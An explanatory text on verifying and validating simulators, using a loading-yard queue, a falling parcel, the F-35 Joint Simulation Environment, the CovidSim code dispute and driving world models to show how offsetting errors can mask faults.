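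The V&V 20 procedure estimates the model error for one quantity under one set of conditions. The standard sets no limit on how large that error may be. Eça, Dowding and Roache (2022) stress in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* that the procedure estimates the error whether or not the result meets anyone's requirements. A supplement, VVUQ 20.1, combines the discrepancies for several quantities, places or moments into an overall assessment.

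### Calibration and held-out data

After measuring a wait of 75 minutes, the analyst could try to find which assumption is wrong. It would be quicker to adjust the average unloading time until the simulator also gives 75 minutes. Adjusting parameters to fit data is called calibration. For the yard, a small increase in the average unloading time is enough, from 10 minutes to just over 10.5.

The analyst has compensated for one error by adding another, which makes the agreement look perfect. The table compares long-run average waits, in minutes, at different arrival rates. All the figures follow from the formula for the yard.

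| Lorries per hour | Real yard | Simulator before calibration | Simulator after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 15 | 10 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| 5.5 | 165 | 110 | 287 |

Calibration makes the simulator more accurate at three lorries an hour but much less accurate at 5.5, where its result was 55 minutes too low before and is now 122 minutes too high. The simulated crew also used to be busy 83% of the time, like the real crew, but is now busy 88% of the time.

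Calibration is often necessary because some parameters are impossible to measure directly. But as Roache points out, matching a number the simulator was tuned to match does not validate anything. Validation starts when the modeller compares the calibrated simulator with held-out data, which is data not used in the tuning. Sargent recommends building the model with part of the historical record and testing it with the rest.

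The held-out data have to differ from the fitting data in a way that can expose the simulator's fault. The calibrated yard simulator would still match another month at five lorries an hour, but it would not match a month at 5.5 or a record of how busy the crew was.

In one of Frochte and Schmidt's tasks, a faulty model passed every held-out test. Agents had to model a battery-driven motor from a description and recordings of its current and speed. They could fit their models to three experiments and had to keep a fourth for checking. The motor was itself a simulation with noise added, so the researchers knew the true answer. An agent running the language model Qwen3.8 produced a model with an error of 1.03 times the noise, including on the fourth experiment. The model also passed five experiments that no agent had seen. Yet over 20 seconds, the modeled motor took in 32.9 kilojoules of electrical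 energy and put out 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy.

In a motor of this type, the same constant links voltage to speed and torque to current, but the agent had fitted it as two numbers, 0.614 and 1.158. Its values for the battery voltage, resistance and inductance were all too low by about the same factor, which exactly offset the mistake, so the current and speed still came out right. Comparing the energy going in with the energy coming out exposed the fault immediately, which more recordings of current and speed could not have done. Frochte and Schmidt could make this check on 68 models, and only this one failed.

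Statisticians have a way to keep calibration from hiding model error. In the approach developed by Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan, the modeller writes each measurement y as a sum. In a simple version,

y(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here x stands for the conditions, θ for the parameters being calibrated, η for the simulator's output and ε for measurement error. The added term δ(x) is the discrepancy, which a National Academies report describes as the difference between model and reality that remains even at the best input settings. In the yard, x is the arrival rate and θ is the average unloading time. With θ at its true value of ten minutes, the discrepancy is 1 minute at one lorry an hour, 5 minutes at three, 25 minutes at five and 55 minutes at 5.5.

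An analyst can't determine the value of the discrepancy term from waiting times recorded at a single arrival rate. At five lorries an hour, a simulated wait of 50 minutes with a discrepancy of 25 fits the data as well as a simulated wait of 75 with no discrepancy. The analyst needs other evidence, such as stopwatch timings of the unloading, which would show that the true average unloading time is ten minutes and that the rest of the gap between simulated and recorded waits must come from the model.

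### The range of tested conditions

The table also shows the risk of testing the original simulator only on quiet days. At one lorry an hour it is a minute out, and the manager might reasonably accept it, but at five an hour it is 25 minutes out. The assumption about unloading times is wrong at both rates, but it matters little when the dock is mostly idle.

ASME's teaching module distinguishes the validation domain, the conditions under which modellers have tested the simulator, from the intended-use domain, the conditions under which someone plans to rely on it. A prediction between tested conditions is an interpolation, and one outside them is an extrapolation. Sargent cautions that a model that has passed tests under many sets of conditions may still not be valid everywhere it is meant to apply. Some philosophers doubt that any finite set of tests can validate a model.

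In another of Frochte and Schmidt's tasks, agents modelled a sled attached to a spring, again with a simulation in place of the real device. Nineteen of their models fitted the recordings to within √2 times the noise. When the researchers tripled the input, the best model's largest error was still only 1.03 times the noise, but the worst model's was 1,035 times. The recordings contained only three levels of force, too few to determine how friction worked, and the agents had made different assumptions about it.

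Modellers can try to predict the error outside the tested range. An abstract in the conference session *Validation Methods* describes a planned supplement to V&V 20 for cases where no experimental data exist. The method takes the upper and lower limits of the model error, E + u_val and E − u_val, at each tested point, then fits one regression to the upper limits and another to the lower limits. The two regressions give an interval for the error at an untested point.

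How well extrapolating the error works depends on whether the error keeps the same pattern. In the yard, the simulator's error is −5 minutes at three lorries an hour and −25 at five. A straight line through these two points predicts −30 at 5.5, but the true error is −55. Working in percentages would do better, because the simulator's estimates are a third too low at every arrival rate in the table. Even that pattern would break if the yard had room for only 20 lorries, because drivers who found it full would leave or block the road. This can't happen in the conceptual model, and tests on quiet days would rarely show it.

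Modellers often cannot test a large system as a whole under all the conditions that matter. They may then validate components and subsystems separately before comparing the complete simulator with whatever data they have. If the components pass but the complete simulator is wrong, the fault is probably in how the components interact.

### From a measured error to a decision

Even after validation, someone has to decide whether to use the simulator. The formal version of this decision is accreditation, which Sargent defines as determining whether a model satisfies specified criteria according to a specified process. Roache would separate the decision from validation, because comparing predictions with data shares no methods with judging whether the agreement is acceptable for a project.

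Developers often decide whether their own simulator is valid. Sargent prefers to involve the users closely when the development team is small, and for large projects he recommends a third party independent of both developers and users. He thinks the third party should work alongside the developers, because a complete review at the end is slow and extremely expensive. He distrusts schemes that add up points for different kinds of evidence, because a model can get a passing score and still have a defect that needs correcting. The scores also look objective even though people assign them by judgement.

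ASME's V&V 10 standard sets the order of work, with verification first. V&V 20 gives a method for estimating model error from the verification and validation evidence. VVUQ 40, a standard for medical devices, addresses how much evidence a decision needs, which the other two do not fix. (ASME added "UQ", for uncertainty quantification, when it renamed the series.) According to ASME (2026), a model's credibility should be proportionate to how heavily a decision relies on it and to the consequences if the decision is wrong. VVUQ 40 supports manufacturers' submissions to the US Food and Drug Administration.

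ASME's worked example concerns the tibial tray, a part of an artificial knee, which comes in several sizes. Engineers use a simulator to find the size most likely to fail from fatigue, and then physically test that size. An error could lead them to test the wrong size, but they would still have a physical test result. A manufacturer who wanted to skip the physical test would rely much more heavily on the simulator and need stronger evidence for it. VVUQ 40 leaves the assessment to what ASME calls "sound engineering judgment", so two reviewers could reach different conclusions from the same file.

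### The F-35 Joint Simulation Environment

The US military spent years getting one simulator accredited. The Pentagon had to complete a programme of operational tests before it could approve full-rate production of the F-35 fighter. Pilots could fly only some of the trials over test ranges, because the ranges did not have the latest enemy systems in realistic numbers. They were to fly the remaining 64 in the Joint Simulation Environment, a set of networked cockpits and software models at a naval air station in Maryland.

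A government team took over the work from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, in 2015 and expected to finish in 2017. The schedule then slipped by nearly a year for every year that passed, according to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the 2021 annual report of the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E. Verification and validation meant comparing the simulator with flight-test data, first for individual components and then for the whole system. DOT&E required the full process to ensure that the simulator accurately represented the aircraft and the threats.

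Validation caused only part of the delay. DOT&E reported that the team had underestimated the effort needed to integrate the hardware and software models and to accredit the result. Experts from three research institutions reviewed the project in 2021 and concluded that it needed more money and staff.

In October 2019 the Pentagon postponed its production decision for the aircraft by up to 13 months because of the simulator's delays, as Host (2019) reported. A year later DOT&E expected the trials in the second half of 2021, but in March 2022 the team was still validating components, according to Breaking Defense (2022). Later that year DOT&E moved its estimate for the trials to August 2023 and warned that further deficiencies could delay them again.

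The process sped up after the operational test team proposed a different approach in late 2022. According to AFOTEC, the Air Force's test centre, the testers joined the verification and validation team and took over management of the simulator programme. An executive committee accredited the simulator on 1 September 2023, and pilots completed the last of the 64 trials on 21 September. Because the testers needed the simulator to finish their own work, they were not an independent third party in Sargent's sense, but they knew its intended use better than an outsider would have.

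DOT&E reported that the simulator went into the trials with 65 unresolved deficiencies against its requirements. It could still be accredited, because the committee had to judge only whether it was good enough for these trials. The public reports don't describe the deficiencies, so outsiders cannot check that judgement.

The range of tested conditions is a harder problem here. The military built the simulator for battles it couldn't stage on a test range, so flight tests could not supply matching data. They could show whether the simulated aircraft and sensors behaved like real ones in the situations the pilots had flown. Applying the results to a dense battle against the newest air defences requires the further assumption that the models still hold there and interact as the real systems would.

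The simulated trials made up the final 42% of the required mission trials, according to DOT&E's *Director's Introduction*, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 in March 2024. Other programmes also had questions about their simulators. DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for 2023 noted limitations in the tests of 26 out of 34 military programmes. It listed inadequately validated or accredited models as one kind of limitation, but did not give a number for each kind.

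The accreditation covered the aircraft as it was in 2023, and the F-35's software has changed since. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, which covers the 2025 fiscal year, reports that engineers began adding a newer model of the aircraft to the simulator in August 2024. The first version was due in late 2025, with too little regression testing for use in operational trials. The team planned to spend the 2026 fiscal year on verification and validation and to seek a new accreditation in the 2027 fiscal year, which began on 1 October 2026.

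## Why an answer to one question does not answer the other

Engineers need flight tests to validate the F-35 simulator no matter how thoroughly they check its code, and agreement with those tests does not prove that the code is correct. The same is true of simulators in general, because verification checks the code, while validation compares the simulator with the real system.

### The argument step by step

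C again stands for the output of the code, M for what the conceptual model implies, and R for what the target system does. For verification, the argument runs:

1. Verification compares C with M.
2. Neither C nor M changes when the target system changes.
3. Therefore verification gives the same result whether the model error, M − R, is tiny or enormous.

The analyst may have used measurements of the yard to choose her conceptual model, but once she has chosen it, the average wait it implies follows from mathematics alone. If the crew got a forklift tonight that halved every unloading time, the real wait would drop from 75 minutes to about five, but the code would still pass the same checks tomorrow.

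For validation, the argument runs:

1. A validation test compares C with a measurement of R, so it reveals only the total error, C − R.
2. The total is the sum of the implementation error and the model error, and two large errors with opposite signs can have a small sum.
3. Therefore a close match does not show that either error is small.

A modeller who has both results can put a limit on the model error:

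|M − R| ≤ |C − M| + |C − R|

Suppose verification shows that the wait computed by the repaired yard program is within a minute of the conceptual model's, and the stopwatch shows that the program's wait is 25 minutes shorter than the real one. If the stopwatch is accurate, the conceptual model's wait must be between 24 and 26 minutes too short.

### A falling parcel

A drone drops a parcel, and an engineer wants to predict how far it falls in a given time. Air drag slows the parcel in proportion to its speed v, so

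v′ = g − k·v

with g = 9.81 m/s² and k = 0.3 per second. Solving this equation gives the true distance after t seconds:

R(t) = (g/k)·t − (g/k²)·(1 − e^(−kt))

The engineer's conceptual model leaves out drag, which gives the textbook formula

M(t) = ½·g·t²

Her simulator computes the fall by Euler's method, in steps of h = 0.1 seconds. In each step it moves the parcel at the speed the parcel had when the step began. The parcel speeds up during the step, so the computed distance is always too short. Adding up the steps gives

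C(t) = ½·g·t² − ½·g·h·t

The table shows the results in metres. Because each figure is rounded separately, some differences are out by a hundredth.

| Time | Simulator (C) | Model without drag (M) | True distance (R) | Implementation error (C − M) | Model error (M − R) | Total error (C − R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4.41 | 4.91 | 4.45 | −0.49 | +0.46 | −0.03 |
| 2 s | 18.64 | 19.62 | 16.22 | −0.98 | +3.40 | +2.42 |
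| 3 s | 42.67 | 44.15 | 33.42 | −1.47 | +10.73 | +9.26 |

The simulator is off by only about three centimetres at one second. An engineer who filmed one-second drops and could measure them to within five centimetres would not detect this error. If she then used the simulator for a three-second drop, it would overestimate the distance by more than nine metres.

The match at one second is a coincidence. The implementation error, −½ght, grows in proportion to time, while for short falls the model error is roughly gkt³/6. The two cancel when t² is about 3h/k, which is 1 for these values. With a step of 0.05 seconds, the best match would have come at about 0.7 seconds.

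Suppose the engineer shrinks the step until the numerical error is negligible. The simulator gives 4.91 metres at one second, and the mismatch with the film grows from 3 centimetres to 46. If she instead adds drag to the equations but keeps the coarse step, the simulator gives 4.08 metres and the mismatch grows to 37 centimetres. Each correction removes a real fault, but she would reject both if she judged them by how closely the simulator matches the film.

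If she verifies first, she can learn from the mismatch. With the numerical error gone, the remaining errors are 0.46, 3.40 and 10.73 metres. They grow almost with the cube of time, as they should if the model lacks a force that increases with speed, so she has good reason to suspect that the missing force is drag. The total errors before verification, −0.03, 2.42 and 9.26 metres, change sign and give her no such clue. Jebeile and Ardourel argue more generally in *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism* that unless modellers take the two steps separately and in order, they will find it hard to judge whether the model is adequate.

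Longer drops would have revealed the parcel simulator's faults, but some errors cancel each other throughout a test. For example, suppose a weight bobs on a spring, and friction shrinks its swings at a rate of 0.1 per second. The simulator leaves out friction and uses backward Euler, a version of Euler's method that takes the rate of change from the end of each step. This method artificially shrinks the swings at a rate of about ω²h/2, where ω measures how fast the spring oscillates and h is the length of a time step. With ω = 2 per second and h = 0.05 seconds, the artificial rate is also about 0.1 per second, so the numerical error makes up for the missing friction. Recording the same spring for longer would not help much. A stiffer spring with ω = 4 per second would reveal the fault, because the artificial rate would rise to about 0.4 per second while the real one stayed at 0.1.

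### The dispute over CovidSim

In 2020 the two questions got mixed up in British politics. Epidemiologists at Imperial College London had built CovidSim, which simulates individual people passing on the coronavirus at home, at school and at work. Report 9, which they published on 16 March, forecast about half a million deaths in Britain if the government did nothing. A lockdown followed within days, although Imperial later said the government had never relied on a single model.

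The team released a cleaned-up version of the code in April. *Modelling behind lockdown was an unreliable buggy mess, claim experts* (Boland and Zolfagharifard, 2020), in the Sunday Telegraph, reported the reaction. David Richards and Konstantin Boudnik, of the software company WANdisco, complained that a single file ran to 15,000 lines, which made it impossible to test the parts separately. They also said that the program could give different results from the same inputs. Researchers at Edinburgh had found a case of this when they repeated a run using a file saved by the first run and got quite different results. They reported the bug and received a fix.

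These complaints concern the implementation, and they would have been just as fair if every epidemiological assumption in CovidSim had been right. Some do not identify an error at all. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, wrote in Communications of the ACM that the complaints about missing comments, the programming language and the file structure were in some sense superficial. He took the complaint about repeatability more seriously, because other scientists must be able to reproduce a result. Overall, he thought the critics had a point about the team's engineering habits, but that untidy code is not necessarily wrong.

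On the same newspaper page, the Oxford epidemiologist Sunetra Gupta raised a problem that correcting the code could not have solved. Imperial assumed that the virus killed about 1% of the people it infected. According to Gupta, the early data fitted that rate if fewer than a tenth of the population had caught the virus by the lockdown, but they also fitted a rate as low as 0.01% if the virus had arrived a month earlier and infected more than half. Because these two assumptions in the conceptual model could offset each other, even a flawless program that matched the recorded deaths would not have shown which fatality rate was right. Gupta wanted antibody tests, which would show how many people had been infected.

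Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge researcher, then reran the released code. CODECHECK (2020), a service he had co-founded to check the programs behind scientific papers, published his certificate on 29 May. According to the University of Cambridge, his output files were identical to those that Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, had generated for comparison. His results mostly differed from the figures in Report 9 by less than 5%. Eglen did not review the epidemiology, as *Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts* (Chawla, 2020) also noted in Nature.

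Eglen's rerun countered the claim that nobody could reproduce CovidSim's results. A rerun is weaker evidence of correct code than verification is, because a program repeats its coding mistakes. The decay program with a rate of 0.9 instead of 1, for example, gives the same wrong answer every time. In the University of Edinburgh's *COVID‑19 Modelling & Epidemiological Analysis*, a modeller who had also reproduced the results goes further, calling the code correct and dismissing a bug in how it started its random numbers as irrelevant.

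Horner and Symons (2020), in *Software engineering standards for epidemiological models*, examined how the team had developed the software. They compared the public files with an international standard, applied as strictly as for aircraft or car controls, and concluded that the simulator did not meet it. They cite research suggesting that software written without such a process will very probably contain at least ten times as many errors. That is a reason to expect coding mistakes, but it doesn't measure how much they changed the forecast. Horner and Symons stated that they did not assess the epidemiological assumptions, and they could not tell from the public files exactly which version of the code had produced Report 9.

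In 2021 computational scientists in the Netherlands, Britain and Poland published a study of CovidSim that took the model as given and tested how much its forecasts depended on its inputs. They narrowed its 940 inputs to 19 influential ones, gave each a range of possible values, and ran the simulator 3,000 times for each of two policy scenarios. The relative uncertainty in the forecast deaths was about three times that in the inputs in the first scenario and about twice in the second. Three inputs, including the assumed effect of social distancing, accounted for roughly half of the variation in the first scenario and two-thirds in the second.

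The researchers then ran a validation test by comparing the forecasts with Britain's recorded deaths. Neither scenario matched them well. The first clearly predicted too few deaths, and in both the epidemic took off too slowly. The mismatch could have come from the inputs, the structure of the model or differences between the simulated policies and the real ones, so this test also showed only the combined error. The Imperial team had never claimed that the settings in Report 9 would match the deaths of the following months.

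*Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9* reports that CovidSim would have forecast the later data well from a higher starting value of R0, the number of people that one patient infects at the start of an epidemic. This suggests that the original value was too low, but it does not validate CovidSim, because the modellers could find the better value only with hindsight.

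The 5% difference Eglen found between results from the old and new versions of the code does not put an upper limit on the implementation error, because both versions could share a mistake. Still, changing the inputs alone gave five or six times as many deaths as Report 9 in a few runs of the first scenario. Splitting the program into 500 files, as Richards and Boudnik recommended, would not have changed that spread.

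### A verified simulator of no particular building

In *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, Saad Saoud (2026) says he verified his simulator but explicitly says he did not validate it. He wanted to know whether faulty carbon dioxide sensors make a ventilation controller perform worse. His program simulates 20 zones in four buildings over 30 days. It passed eleven automated tests, including one confirming that no controller could use information from the future and another confirming that all the controllers faced the same occupants and weather. He writes that such tests establish that the program behaves as declared, but not that it represents a real building. He chose the parameters himself rather than estimating them from measurements.

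His own audit of the output found unrealistic values that had passed the tests. The median carbon dioxide level was a believable 893 parts per million, but one reading in a hundred exceeded 5,600 and the highest was above 8,000. The simulated level of fine dust sometimes fell slightly below zero, which is impossible in a real room. This happened because the program adds random noise to the dust level without preventing negative results. The ventilation decisions do not depend on dust, so this fault did not affect the experiment.

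The main experiment compared an ordinary controller, which used sensor readings, with an ideal one that was given the true carbon dioxide level. Their decisions differed 2.59% of the time, yet air quality, energy use and comfort were almost the same. Saad Saoud attributes this partly to the slow response of carbon dioxide in the simulator, which smooths out the effects of brief wrong decisions. That response depends on a time constant of 45 minutes, which he neither calibrated nor varied. His tests therefore support the claim that these sensor errors matter little in this simulator. Somebody would have to measure how quickly the air in real offices changes before extending the claim to them.

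The negative dust levels could be an implementation error or a model error, depending on what the conceptual model specifies. If it specifies only adding noise, the code is right and the model is wrong. If it also requires the level to stay above zero, the code has a bug. Telling the two kinds of error apart therefore requires a written conceptual model. A world model has no written equations to verify against, because a neural network learns it from data.

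### Can anyone validate a model of an open system?

In 1994 the historian of science Naomi Oreskes and her colleagues argued that models of open systems, which are systems that outside influences can enter, cannot be validated. The yard is an open system because a motorway closure, a strike at the port or a new customer could change the pattern of arrivals tomorrow. Last month's stopwatch records could not rule out such a change.

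The objection succeeds against nearly every simulator people care about if validating a model means proving it true, but the standard definitions require only enough accuracy for a stated use under tested conditions. The manager can have good evidence that the simulated wait is within five minutes of the real one at up to five lorries an hour, and she can withdraw her approval when a new customer arrives.

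This reply doesn't fully answer the objection from Oreskes and her colleagues. To use the simulator tomorrow, the manager must assume that tomorrow will resemble the tested days in the ways that matter, and no comparison with past data can guarantee that. This was a serious problem for CovidSim, because the forecast depended on how people would respond to restrictions they had never lived under. But the objection is no reason to substitute verification for validation. Verification uses no measurements of the target system, so it is even less able to establish how that system will behave.

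### When modellers settle both questions together

Other philosophers object that, in practice, modellers often cannot answer one question before the other. They draw on a problem named after the physicist Pierre Duhem. An experiment never tests a hypothesis by itself, because the prediction also relies on other assumptions, such as that the thermometer works. When the prediction fails, the hypothesis or any of these assumptions could be wrong. With a simulator, the fault could also lie in the methods used to compute the equations. Philosophers call this view holism, because the assumptions are tested against the data together.

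Jebeile and Ardourel describe an argument that the philosopher Eric Winsberg developed in 2009 and 2010. Winsberg claims that when a model is complex and nonlinear, modellers can rarely give a strong mathematical argument that the program's output is close to the exact solution, so they turn to other evidence, such as exact solutions of simpler cases, other simulations and, above all, real data. This evidence supports the model and computing method together, so in his words modellers sanction their results "all at once". His examples include climate science and astrophysics.

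Johannes Lenhard argues that some validation often takes place before verification can start, because a program cannot run until its parameters have values, and modellers often choose those values by comparing the output with data. He also argues in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2018) that tuning and makeshift fixes gradually wear away the boundaries between the parts of a simulator, until modellers can no longer tell which part produces which behaviour.

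Suppose the engineer leaves drag out of the parcel simulator, keeps the coarse step and adjusts g until the simulator matches the film at one second. She ends up with 9.89 instead of 9.81. The errors from the missing drag and the coarse step partly cancel, and the adjusted g compensates for what remains. It therefore no longer describes gravity, and it would be wrong for any other step size.

Margaret Morrison, another philosopher, thinks Winsberg exaggerates. According to Jebeile and Ardourel, she accepts that the mathematical and empirical parts of the work are not completely independent, and that practitioners do not consider the process foolproof. But she argues that past failures of numerical methods do not show that the methods are inherently unsound, and that verifiers have well-developed techniques for particular kinds of error. One of her examples is the use of manufactured solutions,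 which need no data from the target system.

Jebeile and Ardourel supply mathematics that Morrison leaves out. A numerical method is consistent if the error it makes in a single step vanishes as the steps shrink. It is stable, in their sense, if the computed values stay within a fixed limit. For the decay equation y′ = −y, Euler's method multiplies y by 1 − h at every step. With h = 0.1 the values shrink as they should, but with h = 2.5 the multiplier is −1.5, so they alternate in sign and grow. An analyst can work this out on paper. By the Lax equivalence theorem, a standard grid-based method for a linear equation converges to the exact solution if and only if it is consistent and stable.

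The theorem covers only linear equations, so it only partly answers Winsberg, whose claim was about complex nonlinear models. The equations for air and water in a climate model, for example, are nonlinear. Jebeile and Ardourel concede that his account fits a large range of simulators. They expect verification and validation to be easiest to separate where developers use formal methods such as machine-checked proofs, which are most common in fields like aerospace and defence. Boldo and colleagues clearly separated the two when they proved a bound on the numerical error of a wave-equation program without measuring any real waves, but the program was small and the equation was linear.

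Their reply to Lenhard is more widely useful. Modellers may go back and forth between data and code while they look for good parameter values. Once they have fixed the values, they can verify and validate again, using separate evidence for each. If the engineer fixes g at 9.89, the equation without drag gives 4.94 metres at one second, while her program gives 4.45. The difference of 49 centimetres is an implementation error, even though her program matches the film perfectly.

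Winsberg and Lenhard make a good case that modellers of complex systems often can't estimate the error from the code and the error from the model separately. This is consistent with the point that a match with data reveals only the two errors combined. In the fields they describe, modellers often have little evidence beyond that combined error.

### Separate evidence, in repeated rounds

Beisbart (2019) observes in *Should Validation and Verification Be Separated Strictly?* that many practitioners draw a clear line between verification and validation. The two do require different evidence. The engineer can use one run of the parcel simulator for both, but she needs to compare it with the formula ½gt² to verify the code and with the film to validate the simulator. She needs both comparisons because she cannot learn what the equation without drag implies from the film alone, or what the parcel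 did from the equation.

Verification and validation are harder to separate in time. Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation*, note that modellers who find problems in either activity go back and change earlier stages of their work. They also cite Balci's view that both activities continue throughout the project. An analyst who discovers from the stopwatch records that the exponential distribution is wrong will rewrite part of the yard program, and the new code may contain new mistakes. She then has to verify the new code before she compares the program with the yard again, preferably using records she has not yet seen. The two activities also do not need separate teams.

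If modellers cannot verify a simulator well enough to limit its numerical error, they can still report its total error and restrict its use to conditions close to those they tested. That is enough for some purposes. A manager who only asks about an ordinary Tuesday at five lorries an hour needs the right waiting time and may not care how the errors combine. The tested range can be very narrow, though. The original parcel simulator's answer is less than 1% out for a one-second drop, but 16% too short at half a second and 15% too long at two seconds.

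## Realism, reproduced history and agreement between simulators

Comparing a simulator with its target system takes time and money, so developers often rely on evidence that is easier to get. They may show that the simulator looks realistic, that it reproduces past records, or that a second simulator gives the same answer. Each kind can reveal some faults but miss others.

### World models and realistic video

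People are especially tempted to judge a simulator by its appearance when it is a world model, which is usually a neural network that has learned from recordings how a system behaves. A driving world model learns from video from cameras on cars. Given the latest frames and a path for the car to follow, it generates the next frames. To test a driving policy, a developer lets the policy choose an action based on the generated frames, feeds that action to the world model, and repeats this until the simulated car arrives or crashes.

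Verification can establish very little here. Nobody has written equations for the road, so the nearest thing to a conceptual model is the trained network itself. The program that runs the network computes it almost exactly, so the implementation error, C − M, is close to zero and nearly all the error is in M − R, which validation has to find. A tester can still check that the program loads the right network and passes the steering angle in the right units, but these checks will not reveal whether the network has learned that parked cars vanish when the camera turns away.

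Engineers normally trust the simulator when they test a driving policy, but *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) points out that they have to doubt a world model as well as the policy. Developers can compare a world model with reality by running the same policies on real roads, and the paper's framework requires this at its highest level. The paper's claim that the gap between the two is immeasurable, because the model generates futures that nobody has recorded, is therefore too strong. But a recorded drive does show only what followed from the actions that driver took.

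The training data have the same limitation. They contain few examples of what happens after a driver brakes hard on an empty road or drifts towards the kerb, because human drivers rarely do either. A bad policy may do both often. The world model is least reliable for actions that the recorded drivers seldom took, a problem Oefinger and colleagues call the action-coverage gap.

The standard score for generated video, the Fréchet Video Distance, cannot detect this problem. A separate network reduces each clip to a list of numerical features, and the score measures how far the statistics of the generated clips' features are from those of real clips. The calculation does not use the actions, so a world model that generated realistic footage of a car driving straight ahead, whatever the steering command, could score well. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a study of world models for testing robots, reports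 that metrics with no penalty for ignoring actions can rank such models above ones that handle physical interaction correctly.

### The admissibility ladder

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence for a world model intended for testing policies. They adapted the levels from safety standards for vehicles and conventional simulators. A world model must satisfy each level before moving to the next.

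| Level | Evidence required | What a simulated test then supports |
|---|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | The video looks right and stays stable over time | Nothing about the policy |
| L1: action-robust | Different actions lead to correspondingly different futures | The simulator responds to the policy, but perhaps not as the real world would |
| L2: envelope-declared | Reactions match real ones within stated conditions and for a stated time, and the system refuses inputs from outside them | A valid result within those limits |
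| L3: failure-attributable | Testers can tell whether the simulator or the policy caused a failure at or beyond the limits | The same as L2, but failures outside the limits no longer pass unnoticed |
| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Within the limits, simulated results correlate with real ones | Evidence about how the policy will perform in reality |

The researchers then tried the lower levels on two driving world models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. They took 400 clips, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres such as turning or starting, and gave each world model a path to follow. Another neural network inferred the car's manoeuvre and path from the generated video.

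| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet Video Distance (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| A variant more sensitive to faults in motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Clips in which the car made the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest time for which that average stayed within 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produced better images than Epona but followed commands less well, so a developer who chose between these world models by image quality would have picked the one that was worse at responding to a policy. The experiment shows that better images don't guarantee better responses to commands, but it can't show how often the two measures conflict. With only two models, two unrelated scores would rank them in opposite orders half the time by chance. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the Vista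 videos came ready-made with a published benchmark, while the researchers generated Epona's themselves through an adapter.

Neither model reached L2. The researchers compared each generated path with the commanded path, not with the path of a real car. The two can differ on an icy road, where a world model whose car always followed the steering would be wrong. Even by this easier standard, Epona's car stayed within half a lane's width of its commanded path for only 3.2 seconds, or about 100 metres at motorway speed. Each generated frame feeds into the next, so small errors accumulate, and according to *GigaWorld-1* they can eventually change the conclusion about a policy.

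The order of the levels is still a proposal. A developer might find that simulated and real results correlate well (L4) without being able to attribute failures (L3), and the correlation might still be useful. However, it depends on which policies the developer tested. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) cautions that a world model may rank familiar robot policies correctly but misrank one that enters new situations.

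*Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity Enables Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Ultrasound Scanning* (2026) describes a policy that learned in simulation to guide an ultrasound probe and then guided a real one over an artificial body. Whether moving the probe changed the simulated image as it changes a real one mattered more than how realistic individual images were or whether the policy succeeded in the simulator. Those two measures were not enough to predict how well the real scan would go. According to the paper's mathematical analysis, a constant error in the image mainly leaves the probe slightly off target, while an error that varies with the probe's movement weakens the feedback that steers it back.

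### When less physical detail works better

Realism can also mean detailed physics. In an older experiment, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (*Rethinking Sim2Real*, 2022) trained policies to steer four-legged robots through unfamiliar buildings. In the detailed simulation, the policy sent speed commands to a simulated walking controller, which moved the legs, and the program computed forces and contacts 240 times a second. The simple simulation left out forces and leg movements and placed the robot wherever the commanded speed would have taken it, unless something was in the way.

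The researchers then tested the policies on a real Spot, a robot made by Boston Dynamics, in an office lobby. Policies trained in the simple simulation reached the goal in all 15 trials. Policies trained in the detailed simulation succeeded in 40% of trials if the simulator was Habitat and in about two-thirds if it was iGibson. The iGibson policies had succeeded only 20% of the time on the same routes in simulation, so the simulation underestimated their real performance.

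This does not prove that physical detail is harmful. The simple simulation ran much faster, and in one comparison its policies trained for about 500 million steps in three days, while those in the detailed simulation trained for 50 million in seven. The detailed simulation also used the wrong leg controller. Boston Dynamics does not publish the one Spot uses, so the researchers simulated a different one, and the policies adapted to its quirks. Truong and colleagues recommend simple simulation for tasks such as navigation, where the robot's own controller handles the legs. They accept that learning to walk or handle objects dexterously needs detailed physics.

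They also improved the simple simulation by measuring the difference between Spot's commanded and actual speeds 6,000 times and adding similar random differences during training. The success rate was already 100%, but the robot's route efficiency score rose from 83% to between 88% and 89%.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EIDA*, took this idea further with a Unitree Go2, a smaller four-legged robot. They recorded how the robot moved in response to commands, fitted a small neural network to the recordings, and used the network to move the robot in a two-dimensional simulator. A policy trained there reached its goal without a collision in all 20 real trials, compared with 4 of 20 for a policy trained there without the fitted motion. The successful policy also received its five previous speed readings, which may account for some of the gain. The experiment supports fitting a simulator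 to the specific robot being controlled, but it does not compare simple physics with detailed physics, because both policies trained in a simple simulator.

One result from Qian and colleagues shows how much the required accuracy depends on the use. A real robot's policy receives an estimate of the robot's speed, including the estimator's errors, and they imitated this estimate in the simulator. In tests with a simulated wheeled robot, they replaced the estimate with the speed computed from the simulated movement, and the success rate fell by 29 percentage points, or by 45 when the policy also had a planned route to follow. The computed speed matched the simulated movement, but the policy would not receive that signal on a real robot.

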